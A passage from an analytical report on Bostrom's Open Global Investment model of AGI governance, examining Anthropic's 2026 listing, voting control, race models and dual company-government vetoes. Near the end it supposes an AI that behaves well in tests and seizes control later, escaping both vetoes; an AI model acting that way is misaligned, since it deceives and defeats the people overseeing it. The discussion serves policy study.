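Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the offering, before a small dilution from extra shares, but all of that stock is non-voting. Zinner points out that the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and computing also have contracts that govern its financing and rent. The existence of these contractual rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

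The founders' shareholding decides only three of the seven board seats, and the trust elects the other four. The trustees are supposed to be financially disinterested people with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant at the time of the prospectus. Sitting trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely.

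This is a serious attempt at the stronger corporate governance that Bostrom asks for, and it gives a majority of the board to people with no shares to protect. It does not distribute control widely, since the four or five trustees, who choose their own successors, are fewer than the seven founders. After reading the filing closely, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave, after which the trust would take over.

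Bostrom notes that foreign governments could also use their shares to sue a public benefit corporation that does too little for its stated purpose. Delaware law gives this right only to shareholders above a minimum holding, which a government could easily afford. The right to sue might be worth more than a vote that can never win, but a court would probably be reluctant to second-guess how a board balances profit against "the long-term benefit of humanity".

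### What the votes do to the fairness argument

The following rough illustration is this report's own, since neither Bostrom nor the commentators on Anthropic's listing calculated a Gini coefficient for its votes. Suppose seven people hold 50.1% of the votes and the other 49.9% are distributed among everyone else in the way that share ownership is distributed worldwide, with a Gini coefficient of g. Because seven people are a negligible fraction of humanity, the Lorenz curve for everyone else keeps its shape but shrinks to 49.9% of its height, and the area under it shrinks in the same proportion. The new coefficient is therefore 1 − 0.499 × (1 − g).

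This gives 0.950 if g is 0.90 and 0.960 if g is 0.92, compared with Bostrom's figure of 0.958 for the national project. OGI's advantage therefore largely disappears for votes. It may remain for profits, because the founders' special share carries no claim on profits and the other classes could still be as widely held as Bostrom assumes.

The calculation covers only the general vote and leaves out the trust. Like Bostrom's own version, it is also generous to the national project, because it assumes that citizens would have equal influence, which they would not have over a secret government programme. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice-President Harry Truman did not learn of it until Roosevelt died. Still, American voters can eventually remove a government that runs an AGI project, whereas Anthropic's ordinary shareholders cannot remove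 the founders' majority.

Anthropic is not unusual in this. Bostrom observed in 2025 that small groups held the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compared Anthropic's arrangement with those of other founders and of the New York Times. Such a structure lets founders raise money without giving up control, and Bostrom suggests special share classes as one way to make a listing acceptable to them.

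### Who could buy

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic公布向全球散户配售的网络*, reported that Anthropic planned to sell shares in its IPO to individuals in Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain, Japan, Australia and Canada. It named local banks and brokers, including apps popular with small investors such as Revolut and eToro. Australians had one week to apply, according to Information Age's *Australians get chance to buy into Anthropic IPO* (2026).

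Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* that the company was considering setting aside up to a fifth of the offering for individuals. This would be a step towards Bostrom's model for ordinary people, who had mostly had only indirect exposure.

It was a step mainly for people in rich countries. The countries named above, together with the United States, have roughly a tenth of the world's population, and none of them is a strategic rival of the United States. Once trading began, people elsewhere could buy shares if they had a broker with access to Nasdaq and their own government allowed it. But they had to pay the market price, which Bhuiyan put at $97 at the end of the first day, while those who received shares in the offering had paid $83. (The advantage didn't last long: the price closed at $88.91 the next day.)

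Other leading developers were moving in the same direction. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, went public in June 2026. *Anthropic向英国个人投资者配售渠道曝光* (杨, 2026) reported that SpaceX sold $364 million of shares to individuals in Britain. The sale used rules introduced in January that let a foreign company sell shares to the British public without preparing a separate British prospectus. That change, which required no treaty, probably did more for small foreign investors than any pledge by the US government.

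OpenAI was still private, though PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) says it had filed confidentially for a listing. In early November, 杨 cited reports that OpenAI hoped to attract wealthy individuals and family offices in a new private funding round, which people with ordinary savings could not join.

### Rewarding the people who took the risk

Wide ownership leaves open whether the largest owners deserve what they get. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, raised this on LessWrong. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation because he didn't want to contribute to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). OGI seemed to him to legitimise giving founders and early investors extra influence over the future, or enormous returns if they sold, even though he thought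 they had made the world more dangerous. He thought Bostrom's paper should have discussed this.

Anthropic's valuation at the end of its first day of trading was about 1,300 times the valuation at which Dai was offered a chance to invest. An early investor's return would be lower because later share sales diluted the first stakes, but it would still be very large. Dai recalled that investors like him would have put money into a separate vehicle whose manager held the voting rights, so investing would not have given him any oversight of the company's approach to safety.

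Bostrom replied that the link between financial reward and effect on existential risk is weak throughout the economy, and asked whether AI should have a different standard. He suggested a presumption against retroactively confiscating wealth from people who invested their time or money under the existing rules. If their actions were bad, he said, it might be more appropriate to praise them less.

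Bostrom also thought governments could redistribute some of the gains within the model. They might add a 10% marginal tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, or above 1% of GDP. Rates approaching 100% would be confiscatory and therefore incompatible with OGI, but he thought a wide range of lower rates would be compatible.

The point about retroactive confiscation is sound, because a state that takes money from people for breaking rules that did not exist would frighten other investors. But it answers only part of the objection. OGI would also add new assurances against seizure and punitive taxes, and OGI-1 would add subsidies and protection from competitors. A government could refuse to grant these without confiscating anything. Bostrom's example of a tax is also very mild. Someone with a gain of $1.5 trillion would pay the extra 10% only on the last $500 billion, which comes to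 $50 billion, or about 3% of the total gain.

Another reader mentioned a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson that deals better with incentives. Companies would be liable for very large damages after a near miss with dangerous AI, and would have to carry insurance if they might owe more than they could pay. Owners would then bear some of the cost of the risks they create. The proposal avoids the problem of retroactivity because it would apply only to future conduct, and it is compatible with OGI as a form of regulation. However, it would not affect gains that early investors had already made, and it would deter risk-taking only if companies and courts survived the near misses.

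A third reader accepted the model on two conditions: companies would have to put most of the investment into safety research, and existing owners' stakes would have to be diluted or redistributed so that a few early shareholders did not hold most of the votes. The second condition would be hard to meet in a company like Anthropic, where ordinary dilution leaves the founders' 50.1% intact. Reducing that share would require the founders' consent or a law overriding their rights, and such a law would closely resemble the expropriation that OGI forbids.

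The LessWrong moderator who selected the paper for wider attention liked the idea of distributing votes to roughly imitate a global democracy, and suggested that the leaders of an AGI company renounce great wealth. Renouncing it would partly answer Dai and might make the public resent the company less. But the leaders could give up their money and still keep control, because a founder who donated every ordinary share could still help cast the 50.1%.

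Control of a company can also be very valuable even if it pays no dividends. One commenter worried that whoever directs a company can use it for personal ends at other shareholders' expense, for instance by building a superintelligence that favours its builders. Bostrom answered that officials and the heads of nonprofits misuse their positions too, so this counts against OGI only if companies are worse. He thought the answer might depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to be in charge. But this makes the choice of governance model depend on the few people at the top, and wide share ownership was supposed to reduce that dependence.

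### Whether a temporary arrangement would stay temporary

Some readers doubted that the owners of an OGI company would give up control after the interim period Bostrom has in mind. The owners would have had years to accumulate money, votes and political allies. If the company's systems were by then the most capable in the world, a government that wanted to change the rules might depend on those systems for advice.

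The features that make OGI attractive to investors also make this outcome more likely. The protections against seizure would still be in force, because Bostrom sets no date for them to lapse. The assurances and the founders' voting rights could include an end date, but investors who expect most of the profits to come after superintelligence would then pay much less for their shares, and rival states would have less reason to rely on the assurances.

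Any other model would entrench someone too. The officials in charge of a successful Manhattan project might be at least as hard to remove, and they would also control the army. Bostrom's comparison is therefore still somewhat persuasive. But the owners of an OGI company would enter the next period with legal rights that their host government had promised not to take away, and anyone seeking a later settlement would first have to negotiate with them.

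## Racing, oversight and the power to stop

Bostrom also intends wide ownership to make AGI development safer. He hopes that a rival state with shares in an American AGI company would be a little less willing to take dangerous shortcuts to beat it. In support, he cites a model of AI races that he helped develop more than a decade ago.

### What a stake in the rival changes

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

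Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a team can be careful or reckless, and its rival is always safe. A careful team wins with probability 0.3, and its AI is certain to be safe. A reckless team wins with probability 0.6, but its AI is safe only 80% of the time. The expected values are:

- Careful: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (1 − e) = 1 − 0.7e
- Reckless: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (1 − e) = 0.88 − 0.4e

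The team prefers to be reckless only if e is more than 0.4. At e = 0.6, it prefers recklessness by 0.64 to 0.58. If owning shares in the rival lowers e to 0.3, the team prefers to be careful, by 0.79 to 0.76, which removes a 12% chance of disaster.

This might take a large stake. If a state cared only about profits, owning 20% of the rival company, the limit Bostrom suggests for any one country, would add 0.2 to the value of the rival's success. That would lower e from 0.6 to 0.4, where the team is indifferent. A smaller stake could be enough for a state that mainly wants to avoid ending up with nothing. Dividends might matter little to a state that fears military defeat.

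In the full model, teams can choose any level of safety s between 0 and 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. When μ is small, winning depends more on how much safety a team gives up than on its capability.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. If one of n equally safe teams cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, where e is enmity, so the expected gain is seε/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en), capped at 1. Enmity and the number of teams affect safety only through their product, so halving either has the same effect.

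Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting μ at 0.5 gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.6 | 2 teams, e = 0.3 | 5 teams, e = 0.6 | 5 teams, e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 58% | 17% | 83% | 67% |
| Its own capability | 79% | 74% | 88% | 81% |
| Everyone's capability | 72% | 48% | 86% | 72% |

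The values of μ and e are invented, so these figures are not forecasts. Lower enmity helps in every row, which supports Bostrom, but the benefit varies a lot and is smallest when teams know only their own capability. In 2013 the three authors thought teams were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Leading developers now know much more about their own capability, so the smaller benefit may be more realistic.

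A public listing would also change what teams know by forcing companies to disclose more. With the numbers in the table, two teams are safer when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. But public knowledge can be riskier when skill matters more. At μ = 2 and e = 0.6, the risk is about 21% with private knowledge and 27% with public knowledge. So it is hard to say whether disclosure would make a race between listed companies safer.

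The table also assumes that every team's enmity falls. Under US-OGI, Chinese investors would own part of an American company, but Americans would not necessarily own part of a Chinese one, and the Americans' reasons for racing would stay the same. And enmity matters only in the people who decide how fast a company moves. A pension fund with shares in every leading company may not care which one wins, but it can't outvote Anthropic's founders.

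### Why rivals might race anyway

Bostrom accepts that shares would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own AGI projects. AGI could help an army with planning, drones, weapons research and cyberattacks. Even without military uses, it could make one country's economy grow so much faster than others that the country gained military power as a result. The host country might therefore refuse to sell the best systems abroad, or even to its own citizens. Foreign shareholders would then receive profits from a technology their countries could not use.

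A state that foresaw this could decide to build its own AGI even if it owned many American shares and trusted the United States to respect them. Bostrom replies that it would have even more reason to do so if the American project were a Manhattan project or a closely held private company. He claims only that owning shares might make rivals' projects somewhat smaller or less urgent. If it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous, he thinks the prospect of a share in the gains could be enough to persuade rivals to step back.

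This seems right when OGI is compared with a Manhattan project. The argument is weaker when the alternative is an international project, and Bostrom grants that such a project might reassure other countries more. He suggests adding arms control agreements or non-aggression pacts to OGI if stronger assurances are possible, but these are hard to negotiate, and a Manhattan project could add them too.

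US-OGI could also increase the hostility it is meant to reduce. In its basic form, the United States keeps all its current options for holding rivals back, including chip export restrictions. A country that can buy shares but not chips gets a mixed message. The finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that a rival kept well behind might also take more risks to catch up.

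### One company or several

The choice between OGI-1 and OGI-N depends on what is most dangerous about AGI. If AGI is much like other technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices, and no single company would have as much power over how people use it. Investors could buy shares in all the plausible winners, which would protect them if one company became a monopoly.

If the main danger is an AI that its makers can't control, faster progress is less attractive. Bostrom thinks a leading company may need to pause at some critical level of capability while its safety team tests more safeguards. It can't pause for long if a less careful competitor is close behind. He also points out that when one company holds back a harmful product, another may sell it.

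Armstrong and colleagues likewise find that having fewer teams is safer in most cases. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take big risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one will win.

A newer model suggests that companies might be able to pause without a monopoly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two firms whose AI becomes more dangerous the further it gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. In one pattern of behaviour, both firms always develop as fast as they can. In the other, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research and then waits for the research or its rival to catch up, while the follower keeps racing. If they are level, both pause unless they are already too far ahead of the research.

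At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pausing can sustain itself, because a firm will race if it expects its rival to race and may pause if it expects its rival to pause. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient firms all favour pausing, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race. The possibility of a mutual pause helps the case for OGI-N, but only if the firms can come to trust each other. According to research summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make that trust harder to build.

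That paper also separates three parts of the incentive to race: impatience for the benefits, risks that fall on people outside the firm, and competition between firms. A worldwide monopoly would remove the competition, but its owners could still be impatient or careless about the rest of humanity. Spreading the shares widely might make the owners less careless, because more of the people at risk would be owners, but it would help much less if a few founders controlled the votes.

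OGI-1 would be a worldwide monopoly only if other countries cooperated. The United States could license only one company, press its allies to ban competitors and use its influence over the chip supply chain. These measures would reduce the number of teams but could also increase enmity between the remaining teams. In the simplest version of the race model, going from four teams to two achieves nothing if enmity doubles.

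None of the rival models ends competing projects by itself either. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries built Intersputnik alongside the original Intelsat, and several countries launched national or regional satellites. Bostrom doubts that any currently feasible CERN for AGI would be big enough to gain a commanding lead. It would need a binding agreement in which every capable country gave up its own project and banned private ones.

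Supporters of an international project may accept this and conclude that the agreement is what matters. The research organisation Forethought, which published the Intelsat proposal that Bostrom discusses, takes roughly this view. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* attributes most of the benefit to the project having a monopoly on AGI, in law or in practice, and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. It leaves open which way of getting both is most politically feasible.

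By that test OGI-N fails on the first point, though competition between companies may help with the second. OGI-1 could give one company a monopoly at home. But the company's host would be the leading country, and apart from shareholders' rights, the main restraint on that country would be the company's ability to refuse.

### Two vetoes

Under OGI, both the company and the host government would have to favour a development before it went ahead, which Bostrom calls a dual veto. A government with its own AGI project would need only its own approval. He thinks the dual veto could provide more checks and balances than a Manhattan project, especially in versions with some very soft nationalisation. The argument does not apply to an Intelsat-style project, where member states might have more vetoes than OGI provides.

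A second veto helps most when the two veto holders make different mistakes. Suppose the company and the government would each stop a dangerous system half the time, for unrelated reasons. The system would then get through a quarter of the time. But if both mainly worry about losing to China, they will tend to approve the same systems, and a dangerous one will get through closer to half the time.

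With several companies, the corporate veto gets weaker because each company can stop only its own work. If five companies could build a dangerous system and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, there would be only about a 33% chance that all five would refuse.

Events in 2026 suggest that a company's leaders may want to slow down but find it hard to do so alone. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, advocated "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. But calling for a general slowdown is different from using his own company's veto. Two months later Anthropic went public, and its new investors presumably expected it to keep up with its competitors.

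An agreement between the companies would deal with the competitive problem, but agreeing to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Bostrom suggests an antitrust waiver only for OGI-1, although the companies in OGI-N are the ones that would need to agree on a pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that developers work together on safety research. That should be easier to arrange than a slowdown because nobody has to delay a product, but it would not by itself give anyone more time.

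The corporate veto also covers how customers use a system. Anthropic tried to exercise it in its dispute with the Pentagon, and the government's supply chain designation followed. A company can therefore refuse its host government's demands, but the government can penalize it for refusing, and other suppliers may be willing to accept the same demands.

### The government's half

The government's veto is especially important in OGI-N because it is the only one that covers every company in the country. The clearest sign of how the United States intended to use it came on 29 September 2026, when Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes the approach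 as self-regulatory.

The accord has four voluntary steps. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether the controls were working, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Amodei, who signed the accord, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

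These steps mostly strengthen the company's half of the dual veto. Auditors and a board committee are the kind of corporate governance improvements Bostrom wants, and they could help directors notice a danger in time. But they don't give the government a new power to stop a model. Congress could still pass a law, so the government has a veto in principle but no quick way to use it.

Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a motive to expose each other's lapses, but they also share an interest in keeping the rules light. Demands for tighter rules were growing at the time, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

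A voluntary accord could still help. If firms race mainly because they expect others to, a public promise might change that expectation. But each firm would need to know what the others were doing, and the committees that evaluate the audits belong to the companies' own boards. Sharing some audit findings with competitors or a regulator would make a mutual pause easier to sustain.

Even a government that wanted to use its veto might be too slow. Bostrom thinks that if AI went quickly from human level to superintelligence, ordinary regulation could not keep up, because drafting, vetting and introducing rules takes time. Many decisions would also be too novel or technical for a rule to cover. He compares AGI development to a military campaign, which depends on the judgement of commanders in the field and can't be run by issuing regulations. Faster development would therefore make more depend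 on the competence and values of the people in charge.

Bostrom's solution is to bring the government closer to the company. At a minimum, company leaders could meet regularly with a task force of technical experts and senior officials, perhaps joined by congressional leaders and the president when the stakes are high. The government could also place representatives inside the company, or an oversight board could monitor it continuously. The closest arrangement short of nationalisation is a public-private partnership.

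Closer contact would make the government's veto faster but could make it less independent. Officials who spend every day at a company may come to share its optimism, and a company that depends on their approval may stop objecting to what they ask for. Foreign shareholders who fear that the host government might seize the company would worry that it already had people inside. Faster oversight therefore makes it harder to reassure investors, which OGI also needs to do. Bostrom accepts that shareholders might then need extra safeguards.

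### Takeover and a long halt

One LessWrong reader couldn't see how the model dealt with a company that used its AGI to try to take over the world, or with an AGI that tried to do so on its own. Bostrom answered that the host government could guard against a company's attempt by watching companies closely, and that a government lab might try the same thing. He said that OGI "doesn't particularly address" takeover by an AGI, a problem every governance model shares. He again pointed to the two vetoes, since either the company or the government could refuse to proceed with an AI it thought too risky.

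No ownership structure makes an AI safe, but the danger may be greater under some structures than others, because they can differ in how much time they allow for safety work and how likely people are to notice a problem. The company's and the government's vetoes also depend on someone recognising the danger beforehand. If an AI behaved well in tests and seized control later, the company and the government would both have approved it.

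Another reader wanted AGI development to stop until someone could show that it was safe. Bostrom agreed that OGI would presumably not suit anyone who wanted a complete stop. He said that his paper compared ways of developing AGI and did not consider whether developing it was desirable. He also thought AI was more likely to be aligned (its goals would fit with human interests) than to be shut down.

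He then argued that the reader and their family would probably live longer if AGI were developed. Without it they could expect a few more decades at most, while aligned AGI might make their lives extremely long. Suppose someone would live another 40 years without AGI. If AGI arrived in five years, it would either kill everyone or give that person another 1,000 years. Their expected lifespan would be longer with AGI if the chance of alignment were above 3.5%.

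The reader rejected this kind of calculation. They said they would not accept even 99 to 1 odds in humanity's favour, because extinction is permanent and nobody has the right to take such a risk on behalf of everyone else. Bostrom had said that his calculation left out many relevant considerations, and it doesn't address the objection about consent.

Bostrom also compares AGI with no AGI at all, whereas the reader was asking for a halt until AGI was safe. If a ten-year halt raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 60%, the person's expected lifespan would rise from 505 years to 615. Even with a 10% chance of dying during the wait, it would be about 550. So Bostrom's reasoning works against a permanent ban but can support a long pause if the pause improves safety enough.

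He may still be right that a halt is unlikely. The reader pointed to more than 50 British lawmakers who backed the campaign group ControlAI, and to the defeat of a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. These show some political support for regulation, but a worldwide halt is much harder to achieve. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

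OGI permits a halt, but it could make a long one harder for the government to impose. The influential shareholders who are meant to deter a seizure might accept a pause of a few months to protect their investment, but they would oppose a ten-year halt because they would lose a lot of money.

The shared keys that Bostrom suggests for data centres could in principle help enforce a halt, but only where owners have agreed to install them. A lasting halt would also have to cover companies and state projects that never joined the scheme.
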